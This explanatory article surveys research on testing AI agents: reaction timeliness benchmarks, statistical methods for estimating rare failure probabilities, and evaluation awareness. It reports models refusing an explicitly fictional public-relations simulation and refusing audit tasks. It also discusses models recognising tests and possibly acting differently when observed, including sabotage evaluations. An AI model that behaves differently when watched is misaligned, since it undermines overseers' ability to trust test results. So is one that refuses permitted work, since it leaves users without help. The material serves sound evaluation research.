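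GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score in the original tests, 42 per cent, but scored zero on these scenarios. At its lowest setting, it scored 5 per cent on them. When Froger and colleagues removed the delay caused by the model's writing, the score at the highest setting rose to 34 per cent, so the model could work out what to do in about a third of the cases, but not quickly enough.

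Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists no submission later than September 2025, so those scores don't show how well current agents meet deadlines.

A slow reaction can have several causes. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests agents that operate software through its graphical interface. It separately measures when the environment changes, when the agent can observe the change, when it commits to a decision and when its action arrives. A backup agent that checks once an hour may not be able to see a bad file for almost an hour, and a faster model would not shorten that delay.

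Testers can also separate slow answers from wrong ones by stopping the clock. *GPTNT* (2026) has models work together to defuse a simulated bomb, and the countdown can either run or pause while a model is writing. An agent that fails only when the countdown runs can do the task but takes too long.

Average reaction times can mislead because they usually leave out the events an agent missed. Suppose one agent responds to half the events in 10 seconds and misses the rest, while another responds to the same half in 10 seconds and the rest in 100 seconds. The first agent's average is 10 seconds and the second's is 55, although the second agent is better. SentinelBench also excludes failed tasks, so the sleeping agent's faster median at 40 minutes is weak evidence of which version is safer.

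The share of events that the agent dealt with before a deadline is more informative, since a missed event then counts as late. The deadline should depend on how soon the harm would occur. If the company keeps 24 hourly copies and every new one is bad, the last good copy disappears after about a day, and the 16-second difference between the two versions of GPT-5.4 is irrelevant. If a disk will be full in one minute, those 16 seconds could determine whether the agent responds in time.

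### Was it the right response?

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's response to an event separately from the larger task, because a quick response can still be wrong and an agent can handle an event well but fail the task for another reason.

In the 200 tasks, a main agent hands parts of a job to subagents and keeps working while their results come in. The tasks cover eight situations, with 25 tasks each, including a late result that shows finished work is wrong, an out-of-date report, and a subagent that fails. The harness holds each result back until set conditions are met, such as when the main agent has finished the work that the result contradicts, so the event arrives at a similarly awkward moment in every run. A time limit on the holding prevents the run from getting stuck.

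For each event, the researchers wrote a list of requirements that the agent can't see. It covers what the agent must change, what it must leave alone, what it must not do and what it must check again. The process score *P* is the average over the parts of the list that apply, and the outcome score *Q* measures whether the final result meets the requirements. Both run from 0 to 1, and the event's score is

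100 × (*P* + *Q*)/2

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra had to add requirements that arrived late to a research proposal. It added them and kept the original goals but never properly checked the revision, so *P* was 2/3. The final proposal was right, so *Q* was 1 and the event scored 83. A score based only on the outcome would not have shown that the revision wasn't properly checked.

The table gives the average event score for each of the nine agents. It also gives the share of tasks they completed when results arrived one at a time during the work, and the share when all the results arrived together after the subagents had finished.

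| Agent | Event score | Tasks completed, results one at a time | Tasks completed, results together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1 | 38.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 38.2 | 18.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 33.4 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 34.3% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6 | 34.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 29.8 | 17.0% | 19.7% |
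| Kimi K2.5 | 26.1 | 19.2% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 19.2 | 12.3% | 18.3% |

The agents rank quite differently on the two kinds of score. Under the same conditions, Qwen3.7 Plus is third at handling events but seventh at completing tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro is sixth at handling events and third at completing tasks. Every agent completed fewer tasks when results arrived during the work, though some of the differences are small.

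To interpret the event scores, Zeng and colleagues took three of the agents and replaced their responses with work the same model had produced without seeing the event. These runs still scored between 4 and 16, because leaving valid work unchanged counts toward the score. Programs written with full knowledge of the requirements scored between 96 and 99. The best agent scored 45, well above what an agent would get by ignoring the event but far below what was possible.

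The agents scored lowest when a subagent failed (12 on average) and when an old report arrived a second time (9 on average). The right response to a repeated report is mainly to hold back, as with an alarm that someone has already dealt with. But a run that ended before the event arrived also scored zero, so these averages mix poor responses with early finishes. Reporting the two separately would help, as with the sleeping agent in SentinelBench.

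Telling agents to reconsider their plans helps little. When the researchers instructed three agents to rebuild their plan after every result, event scores rose by only about three points.

### Events nobody described

In SentinelBench, the user tells the agent in advance what to look for, and in Async-RBench, the main agent knows that its subagents will report. An agent may get neither kind of warning before a critical event.

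*ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) comes somewhat closer to this. It tests agents that keep a user's timetable up to date by reading the user's chats, without being told which messages matter. GPT-5.1 reacted correctly in only 26.7 per cent of the scenarios. The agents often acted when they shouldn't have, and they struggled with cancelled plans. However, their task was to find plans in chats, so a new plan was hardly unexpected.

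In these short tests, a long silence is also stronger evidence that no event is coming than it would be in real use. At the start of a SentinelBench task, the chance that the event will come is 80 per cent. After nine minutes without it, the chance has fallen to about 29 per cent, because most of the possible moments have passed. An agent trained on such tasks could learn to stop watching after a long silence. For the backup agent, if corruption occurs at a constant rate, the risk in the next hour is the same after three quiet weeks as it was at the start. The longest runs in both SentinelBench and Async-RBench last about 40 minutes, which is too short to show how an agent behaves after weeks of silence.

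The stakes are mostly low as well. SentinelBench's tasks include liking songs, following artists and counting notifications, and the most consequential are small share trades. Most of the events also leave lasting traces, such as an email that stays in the inbox, so an agent that checks late can still find them. Maldaner and colleagues leave very brief events, such as a dip in a share price, for future work.

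A closer test would ask the agent to watch for one thing and then let something else go wrong. For example, a user might ask to be told when a software project reaches 2,000 stars, and before it does, someone posts the project's administrator password on the same site. None of SentinelBench's 100 tasks is like this. A tool that waits for the star count would ignore the password, as designed, while an agent that keeps browsing the site might read it. The harness that was cheaper and more successful in SentinelBench could well do worse on such a test.

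## How can the probability of a very rare failure be estimated?

If the backup agent mishandles one corrupted backup in five, or even one in fifty, a tester can measure the failure rate by staging a few hundred corrupted backups and counting failures. A failure that happens once in a million attempts is much harder to measure this way. Several techniques can estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs, and researchers have recently adapted them to language models. So far they work on short pieces of text, but most don't yet work on an agent's three-week episode.

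### What plain sampling costs

The simplest method is to run the agent *N* times and divide the number of failures by *N*. If each run fails with probability *p*, the expected number of failures is *Np*, and chance makes the actual number vary around it with a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − *p*) / (*Np*)) ≈ 1/√(*Np*) for small *p*

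The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. Seeing that many takes about 100 million runs if the agent fails once in a million runs, and about 100 billion if it fails once in a billion. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

A rough estimate takes fewer runs. Yang and colleagues, for example, ask how many runs it takes for 95 per cent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, *p*. Plain sampling needs about 3/*p* runs for this, the same number as in the rule of three, which is still about 3 million runs for a one-in-a-million failure.

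Even billions of runs can give an imprecise estimate of a very rare event's probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared its estimates with reference values from 4.3 billion runs of very small models. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in that many runs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48 per cent.

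Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem earlier. Road deaths in the United States occur roughly once per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. Measuring that rate to within 10 per cent would take about 10 billion miles and 100 deaths. Engineers therefore turned to accelerated testing, in which they make simulated drivers cut in or brake hard much more often than real ones do, then correct the crash rate for the difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites research on rare failures in autonomous driving as a forerunner.

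### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Statisticians call this correction importance sampling. Let *x* stand for everything that chance decides in a run, *r*(*x*) for its probability in real use, and *t*(*x*) for its probability in the altered test. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability in real use is the sum of *r*(*x*)*F*(*x*) over all possible runs, and multiplying and dividing each term by *t*(*x*) doesn't change it:

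*p* = Σ *r*(*x*) *F*(*x*) = Σ *t*(*x*) × [*r*(*x*)/*t*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*)

The last expression is an average over runs of the altered test. To estimate it, the tester runs that test repeatedly, weights each failure by *r*(*x*)/*t*(*x*), adds up the weights and divides by the total number of runs.

In real use, about 0.1 per cent of the backup agent's ten-hour episodes contain a corrupted backup. Suppose the tester puts one in half of the test episodes, and the agent fails only when a backup is corrupted. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the agent mishandles 20 per cent of corrupted backups, 1,000 test episodes produce about 100 failures with a total weight of 0.2. The estimate is 0.2/1,000, or one failure in 5,000 episodes, with a relative error of about 9.5 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 550,000 episodes to be as precise. Here, multiplying the base rate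 by the probability of mishandling gives the same estimate, but importance sampling also works when the tester changes many things at once.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered test rarely produces some of the ways to fail. Suppose an agent can destroy a database in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The test makes the first happen in half of all runs but the second only once in 100 million runs. In 1,000 runs, the tester will almost certainly see only the first and estimate the total at about one in a million, half the true value, with no sign of the error in the results. If the second does occur, it has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10 per cent. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, even though nearly every individual estimate is too low.

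The ideal test would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal *p*, and one run would give the exact answer. But the tester would already have to know *p* to build that test.

### Splitting a disaster into stages

Splitting is an alternative that leaves all the probabilities as they are. It breaks a rare outcome into a series of likelier stages and multiplies their probabilities, each one conditional on having reached the stage before:

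*p* = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × …

For example, suppose the company keeps 24 hourly copies and, from some point on, every new backup is corrupted. The agent has a day to notice before it deletes the last good copy. A tester could divide that day into six four-hour stages. If the agent has a 0.1 probability of getting through each stage without noticing, it loses the database with a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

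The tester starts 1,000 runs at the first corrupted backup and stops them after four hours. In about 100 of them, the agent hasn't noticed anything. The tester saves these, starts 1,000 new runs from them, and stops those after another four hours. After six such stages, or 6,000 runs, the tester multiplies the six shares of runs in which the agent noticed nothing. The product estimates the probability that the agent notices nothing for 24 hours.

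Each share has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. In the ideal case of independent stages, these variances add up to roughly 0.054, and the square root gives a relative error of about 23 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.054), or 18 million, runs to reach the same relative error.

In practice the error is larger because the restarted runs share ancestors. By the last stage, most of them may descend from a few early runs in which the agent happened to misread the same log line, so 1,000 restarted runs provide less information than 1,000 independent runs would.

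Splitting takes the agent's history into account. An agent that has missed the problem for twenty hours has twenty more reports of success in its context, so it may be much more likely to miss it again. The restarted runs include that history, so the later shares reflect it. If the tester measured only the first four hours and raised the result to the sixth power, the estimate could be far too low.

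Splitting also needs some measure of how close a run is to failure. The number of good copies left works well here, but often no measure is so obvious. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) studies machines and other engineered systems, where a simple measure might count the parts that have failed. This count can be useless when the disaster depends on timing, for example when parts must fail in a certain order. Two systems with the same broken parts can look equally close to disaster even though one of them can no longer reach it. The paper's method works backwards from the disaster to calculate which combinations of timers can still lead to it. This requires a complete formal model of the system, which nobody has for a language model agent.

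### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach is to measure how close each test case comes to failure and extrapolate to a larger number of cases. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a harmful request ten times in a row and still comply once in a hundred attempts. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

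1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ)

A few queries with the largest elicitation probabilities often account for much of this risk, so Jones and colleagues studied how the largest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value such that only one query in *n* has a higher elicitation probability. The researchers found that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks roughly as a power of *n*, so it falls by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

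Jones and colleagues chose this pattern for theoretical reasons as well as for its fit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. The researchers assume the shape called Gumbel for the score −ln(−ln *e*), which makes the highest scores rise in a straight line with ln *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

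For example, suppose *Q*(100) is 0.01 per cent and *Q*(1,000) is 0.1 per cent. Then −ln *Q* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will reach 3.9 at 100,000 queries, which corresponds to a *Q* of about 2 per cent. So if the worst of 1,000 test queries produces the failure once in a thousand attempts, the worst of 100,000 would be expected to produce it about once in fifty.

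To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

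The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A tester therefore has a good chance of getting a useful forecast but can't rule out a very inaccurate one.

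The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Predictions of the overall chance of a bad answer across up to 500,000 queries, based on 1,000 queries, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by 2.5. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the simpler method underestimated the risk from the worst query 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method.

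Jones and colleagues also tried the method on choices that an agent might face. They generated 100,000 system messages that gave the model different roles and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would make changes that temporarily shut it down. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

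This approach could work for the backup agent. Each "query" would be a different corrupted backup together with the log that came before it. The tester would save 1,000 such situations, run the agent 100 times from each, and extrapolate from the ones it mishandled most often. This requires 100,000 short runs but no access to the model's internals. The repeats are necessary because the method can't extrapolate if every measured failure rate is zero.

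### Random inputs

Jones and colleagues treat both the query and the answer as random, while most other estimators for language models treat only one of them as random.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model would output a particular token when given random inputs. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. The models always output the most likely next token, so only the inputs were random. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have returned zero.

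Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. One calculates which input tokens push the model towards the target output and makes those tokens more frequent. The other changes the input one token at a time, which lets it find combinations of tokens that matter only together. This second method did better on the larger models. Both resemble red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator if the tester can calculate the importance weights.

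Wu and Hilton's most promising alternative to searching for a failing input is to record the model's internal activations just before the output, split each record into two components, and recombine the components as if they were independent. From 65,536 records, this makes more than 4 billion combinations. Importance sampling, which does search for failing inputs, was more accurate in their experiments. But they point out that searching would be hopeless if, for example, the model calculated a cryptographic hash. Nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, but they could still estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

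Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the same task. Their method samples from a distribution fitted to the model's activations and measures how far the target token is behind the leading one in each sample. At each stage, it discards the samples where the target is furthest behind, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly, until the target token leads. This avoids many of the zero estimates that searching for inputs produces. However, the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the distribution fits.

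They also show that the choice of the best estimator depends on how testers score the errors. Wu and Hilton's score becomes infinite when an estimate is zero. To prevent this, they adjusted all estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a different loss for an estimate *u* when the true probability is *q*:

loss = ∫ from *q* to *u* of (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*

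The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The formula is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator minimizes its expected loss by reporting its best estimate. The exponent α determines whether underestimates or overestimates get the larger loss. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same loss as one ten times too high, and when α is above 1.5, the low one gets a larger loss.

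When α was 1.5, splitting was the best of the four methods on two of the three models and tied for best on the third. Recombining activations tends to overestimate, so it did better than splitting when α was 2. A company deciding whether to let an agent delete backups may well prefer an estimator that errs on the high side, for the same reason it may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

### Random outputs

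Yang and colleagues do the opposite, keeping the prompt fixed and treating the output as random. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, slightly changes the model's weights so that it produces the rare output much more often. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, so that it doesn't settle on one unnatural way of producing the event. The tester then samples from the altered model and corrects for the change. Since the model writes one token at a time, the correction for a whole output is a product:

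weight = product over all tokens of (original probability of the token / altered probability of the token)

The most extensive tests estimated the probability that a particular token would appear in a short text by GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. In texts of 50 tokens, it needed about 1,100 samples for 95 per cent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 92 million for plain sampling.

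The gains were much smaller when the event required three particular words in a given order. The table shows the efficiency compared with plain sampling, again including training.

| Probability of the three words in order | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 0.017 times |
| 1 in 9,700 | 0.42 times |
| 1 in 33,000 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 170,000 | 7.6 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 35 times |

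For events more common than about one in 10,000, plain sampling took less compute, because training the altered model uses a fixed amount. So there is no reason to use the method on an agent that mishandles 2 per cent of corrupted backups. When the three words could appear in any order, the method was only 11 times as efficient as plain sampling, even at one in 270,000, probably because the altered model had to cover every possible order.

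Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also keep the prompt fixed, but they leave the model unchanged and use a form of splitting. They generate many outputs at once, pausing at regular checkpoints to group the unfinished outputs by how likely each seems to lead to the rare event. They then give every group about the same number of copies and divide the group's total weight equally among them.

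Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 unfinished outputs, each with a weight of 0.001, into ten groups. If the most promising group contains only two outputs, its total weight is 0.002. After copying, it contains 100 outputs with a weight of 0.00002 each. The estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs that show the rare event. Because copying preserves each group's total weight, the estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, although bad groups make it less precise.

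A poor grouping can make the estimate much less precise. In the main test, a model with 33 million parameters wrote stories, about one in 80,000 of which were highly toxic. When Liu and colleagues grouped the unfinished stories only by their toxicity so far, Weighted Ensemble was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because the first few words of a story don't reliably indicate how it will end. It was about twice as efficient as plain sampling with the best grouping, which used the model's internal representations early on and toxicity later. Even with that grouping, its estimates averaged 1.3 in 100,000 with a spread of 2 in 100,000, so a single estimate could easily be far off.

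A gain of two is much smaller than a gain of 800, but it was measured on far less rare events. At a probability of one in 80,000, the figures for three words in order suggest that Iterative Unalignment would be only a few times as efficient as plain sampling. Yang and colleagues also chose events for which they could easily tell the model which tokens to favour, whereas nobody has such a convenient signal for toxicity, let alone for a badly handled backup.

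Weighted Ensemble also lets testers reuse their samples if they change their definition of failure. This is useful because testers who read an agent's logs often discover kinds of harm that they hadn't defined in advance. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of one level of toxicity, then lowered the threshold and used the same samples again. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that used internal representations stayed within about 2 per cent of the reference value at the lowest threshold. Two methods that had learned to produce the original event underestimated the new event's probability by about 60 per cent.

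The table shows what each method treats as random and the rarest events in its main tests.

| Method | What is random | Rarest events | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton's estimators | Input | 1 in a billion | 1 to 4 layers |
| Parulekar and Liu's splitting | Input | 1 in a billion | The same small models |
| Iterative Unalignment | Output | 1 in a billion | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters |
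| Weighted Ensemble | Output | About 1 in 80,000 | 33 million parameters; about 7 to 8 billion for more common events |

Testing the backup agent on unusual kinds of corruption requires random inputs, while catching an occasional wrong deletion requires random outputs. An estimate of how often the agent causes harm in real use has to include both kinds of randomness.

### Why week-long episodes are out of reach

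In importance sampling, small differences multiply over a long output. Suppose the altered model differs so little from the original that the logarithm of the ratio for each token has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the steps are independent, the effective share of the sample over *L* tokens is about

e^(−0.01*L*)

The share is 61 per cent for 50 tokens but 0.005 per cent for 1,000 tokens, so at that length 1,000 samples hold less information than one good sample. It is practically zero for the 100,000 tokens that an agent could easily produce in three weeks. Yang and colleagues kept most of their gains as texts grew from 10 to 50 tokens, which is still only a couple of sentences. Their efficiency fell from about 1,750 to 950 times that of plain sampling.

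A tester can avoid much of this problem by altering the model only for the few steps in which it makes the critical decision. All the other steps then have a ratio of exactly 1. Staging a corrupted backup is even simpler because the tester changes one thing outside the model and applies one known weight, however long the episode lasts.

Splitting has a different problem with long routines: nobody can calculate the ideal measure of progress, which is the probability that a run will end in failure given what has happened so far. Yang and colleagues explain that even for ten tokens from GPT-2 Small, the calculation would mean adding up about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences, and that the measure's value before the first token is the probability the tester wants to know. Testers can instead reward a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, but if this substitute overlooks some ways to fail, the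 estimate will usually be too low.

During the backup agent's quiet weeks, there may be almost nothing to measure. The disk will corrupt a file regardless of what the agent has done, so no run is closer to that event than another. The six-stage example works only because it starts after the corruption and the agent then loses its good copies one at a time. If the agent can cause the disaster with one wrong command, there are no obvious stages leading up to it.

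Agents also use tools that have state. Liu and colleagues can copy an unfinished story by copying its text, but a tester copying an unfinished episode has to copy the disks, databases, mailboxes and clock as they were at that moment. Each copy needs its own set so that the runs don't interfere with each other. This is feasible in a self-contained simulator that can save its state, but not if the agent sends email to real people or calls an outside service.

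Iterative Unalignment also requires the model's weights, and the best version of Weighted Ensemble requires its internal representations. Someone testing another company's model usually has access to neither.

Finally, it is hard to check an estimate for a long episode. Yang and colleagues could verify theirs because a single token's probability is easy to calculate precisely from a model's own predictions. There is no similarly easy way to calculate the probability that an agent destroys the last good copy. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world, neither of which they tested.

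### The assumed mix of situations

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution of situations that the tester assumed. Suppose the agent mishandles 1 per cent of backups that are cut short and 40 per cent of those with a few wrong bytes. If 80 per cent of the corrupted backups in the test are cut short and 20 per cent have wrong bytes, the overall failure rate is 8.8 per cent. If the two kinds are equally common in real use, the same agent's failure rate there is 20.5 per cent.

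A tester who later learns how often each kind of corruption occurs in real use can reweight the results to match. But reweighting can't account for a kind that never appeared in the test. A small statistical error can therefore be misleading, since it covers only the effects of chance and not mistakes about what the agent will encounter. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their much larger "deployment" sets from the same source, so their results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be if users began to ask for different things. Records of real use can make the assumed mix more realistic, but they may still lack the rarest situations.

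Wu and Hilton suggest another use for an artificial distribution. They are concerned about a model that looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only if it finds them. A tester could construct a distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to any situation the model could meet in real use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action under that distribution. If the estimate were reliably above zero, the tester would know that at least some situations lead the model to take that action, though the estimate would not predict how often the model will fail in practice.

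## Do evaluations contain too many dramatic situations?

Testers stage emergencies because waiting for real ones could take decades. The easiest tests of this kind to run consist entirely of emergencies, which are very rare in the agent's real work. This mismatch limits what testers can conclude about real use, and it may also change how the agent behaves.

### Seven days of scandal

*Crisis-Bench* (Lin, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with no quiet periods. The agent runs public relations for a company when a scandal breaks. Each of the 80 storylines, drawn from eight industries, has seven rounds that represent seven days. In each round, a second model picks an event from a prepared pool, such as a leak of confidential facts, and the agent responds with a public statement. The agent can also recall products, pay compensation or dismiss executives. A third model rates the response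 using only what the public would know, and a formula turns the ratings into a share price that starts at $100.

The simulation produces scandals on demand and gives every model the same storylines. GPT-5-mini earned the most public trust of the twelve models, but it promised more expensive remedies than GPT-5.1 and finished with a lower share price ($64 versus $68).

Crisis-Bench has no ordinary days, so it can't show whether GPT-5-mini would also order a recall after one mild complaint. The agent never has to notice that something is wrong, because every storyline starts with the scandal already in the news. The agent's instructions present the exercise as fiction for education and safety research, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still consistently refused the job. Lin and colleagues call the simulation a "laboratory setting" and don't claim that it captures the confusion of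 a real crisis.

### Who chose the emergencies?

Testing an agent on chosen emergencies cannot by itself show how often it will fail in use, because that also depends on how often emergencies occur. Even the measured failure rate in emergencies depends on how hard the testers looked for failures. Many developers audit their models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the users and tools for the model under test. If the tested model refuses or suspects a test, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of attempts and the auditor makes ten independent attempts, the chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Treating that figure as the chance of misbehaviour in a single conversation would overestimate it about eightfold.

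The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what happened in the last attempt, in any attempt, and on average over all attempts.

They also found that an auditor can add unwanted drama. Some scenarios were meant to contain only ordinary research, but the auditor had instructions to find misalignment and sometimes changed the task. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught models to solve homework problems instead of helping pupils learn, and the tested models sometimes refused to take part. In a later version, the researchers removed the instructions to find misalignment.

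### A crisis as a clue

Dramatic situations can also lead an agent to recognize that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Suppose 1 per cent of all episodes are tests, half of the tests contain a crisis, and one in 100,000 real episodes contains a crisis. Out of 10 million episodes, 100,000 are tests, and 50,000 of these contain a crisis. The other 9.9 million are real, and 99 of these contain a crisis. An agent that knew these figures and encountered a crisis should put the odds of a test at 50,000 to 99, or about 500 to 1. If only 1 per cent of tests contained a crisis, there would be 1,000 staged crises to 99 real ones, and the odds would fall to about 10 to 1.

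In general, if *t* is the share of episodes that are tests, *a* the share of tests with a crisis and *b* the share of real episodes with one,

odds of a test, given a crisis = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [*a* / *b*]

The table shows what it would cost to make a crisis less revealing.

| Tests that contain a crisis | Odds that a crisis means a test | Test episodes needed for 30 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 to 1 | 60 |
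| 1% | 10 to 1 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 1 | 30,000 |
| 0.001%, as in real use | 1 to 99 | 3 million |

One company can't change these odds much by itself. A model's expectations come from everything it learned in training, including other people's published tests, so a company that adds quiet episodes only to its own test hardly changes what the model infers from a crisis.

Realistic surroundings help, but they may not be enough to convince an agent that a crisis is real. If the files, tools and messages in a test are of a kind twenty times as common in real use as in tests, and this clue is independent of the crisis, the odds that the situation is a test fall from 500:1 to 25:1. If the odds start at 10:1, they fall to 1:2, so the agent should think the crisis is probably real.

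All these figures are assumptions, and nobody has shown that models reason this way. But if an agent did, then when a real backup came out corrupted, it would be almost certain that someone had staged the problem. It might then be especially careful because it expected a grader, or it might delete the last good copy because it thought no real data was at stake.

### What gives a test away

Souly and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the environment. A request to help with something dangerous may look like a test because real users seldom ask for it, while a fake file system may do so whatever the user asks for.

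This distinction matters because suspicion caused by the task doesn't necessarily invalidate a test. Souly and colleagues argue that if agents receive the same mix of tasks in tests and in real use, the tasks should arouse the same suspicion in both, and the test remains representative. A test full of emergencies doesn't have the same mix as real use, but the argument still works for a single emergency, where the damaging clues are those found only in the staged version. A staged corrupted backup should look no more suspicious than a real one if everything around it, including the weeks of log before it, looks the same.

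To separate the two causes, Souly and colleagues collected records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks in these records and ran them again in a simulator that imitated Claude Code's tools and instructions. They then showed models pairs of records and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On these ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But all the models picked out the scenarios that offered an opportunity for sabotage, and their reasoning often mentioned that the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high.

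This is the closest thing to direct evidence that dramatic situations reveal to models that they are being tested. The simulator had removed most of the clues in the environment, and the models still recognised the dramatic tasks as tests. However, the study covered only four models from 2025 and one organisation's coding work, and newer models may notice flaws in the simulator that these models missed.

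Models can also recognise undramatic tests, so replacing every emergency with plain questions would not hide that an evaluation is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests, many of them plain question-and-answer exercises, and 333 records of real use. When one record of each kind was picked at random, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

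In another part of the study, six models labelled real coding conversations as tests about half the time. A model that so often mistakes ordinary work for a test may well mistake a real emergency for one too. But Li and colleagues measured the models' ability to recognise tests by asking them directly, and models may not use this ability during a job.

Testers often search an agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent didn't recognize the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six models with public weights. At each model's best layer, their measure separated test questions from ordinary conversations fairly well, but it barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with a correlation always below 0.19.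 Almost no answers mentioned one, so there was little for the measure to predict. They also cite a model that mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on its alignment.

### Attempts to look real

If test results are unreliable when an agent recognizes the test, the obvious remedy is to make the test more convincing. OpenAI has compared tests with production traffic for this purpose, and others have tried to improve the simulated scenes.

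In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri's auditor draft four versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticised each version, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy chose the result that looked most like real use. The tested model then compared the full record of the audit with a record of a real conversation. The table shows how often it judged the audit more realistic, which would be 50 per cent if it couldn't tell the two apart.

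| Model | Ordinary audit | Revised audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

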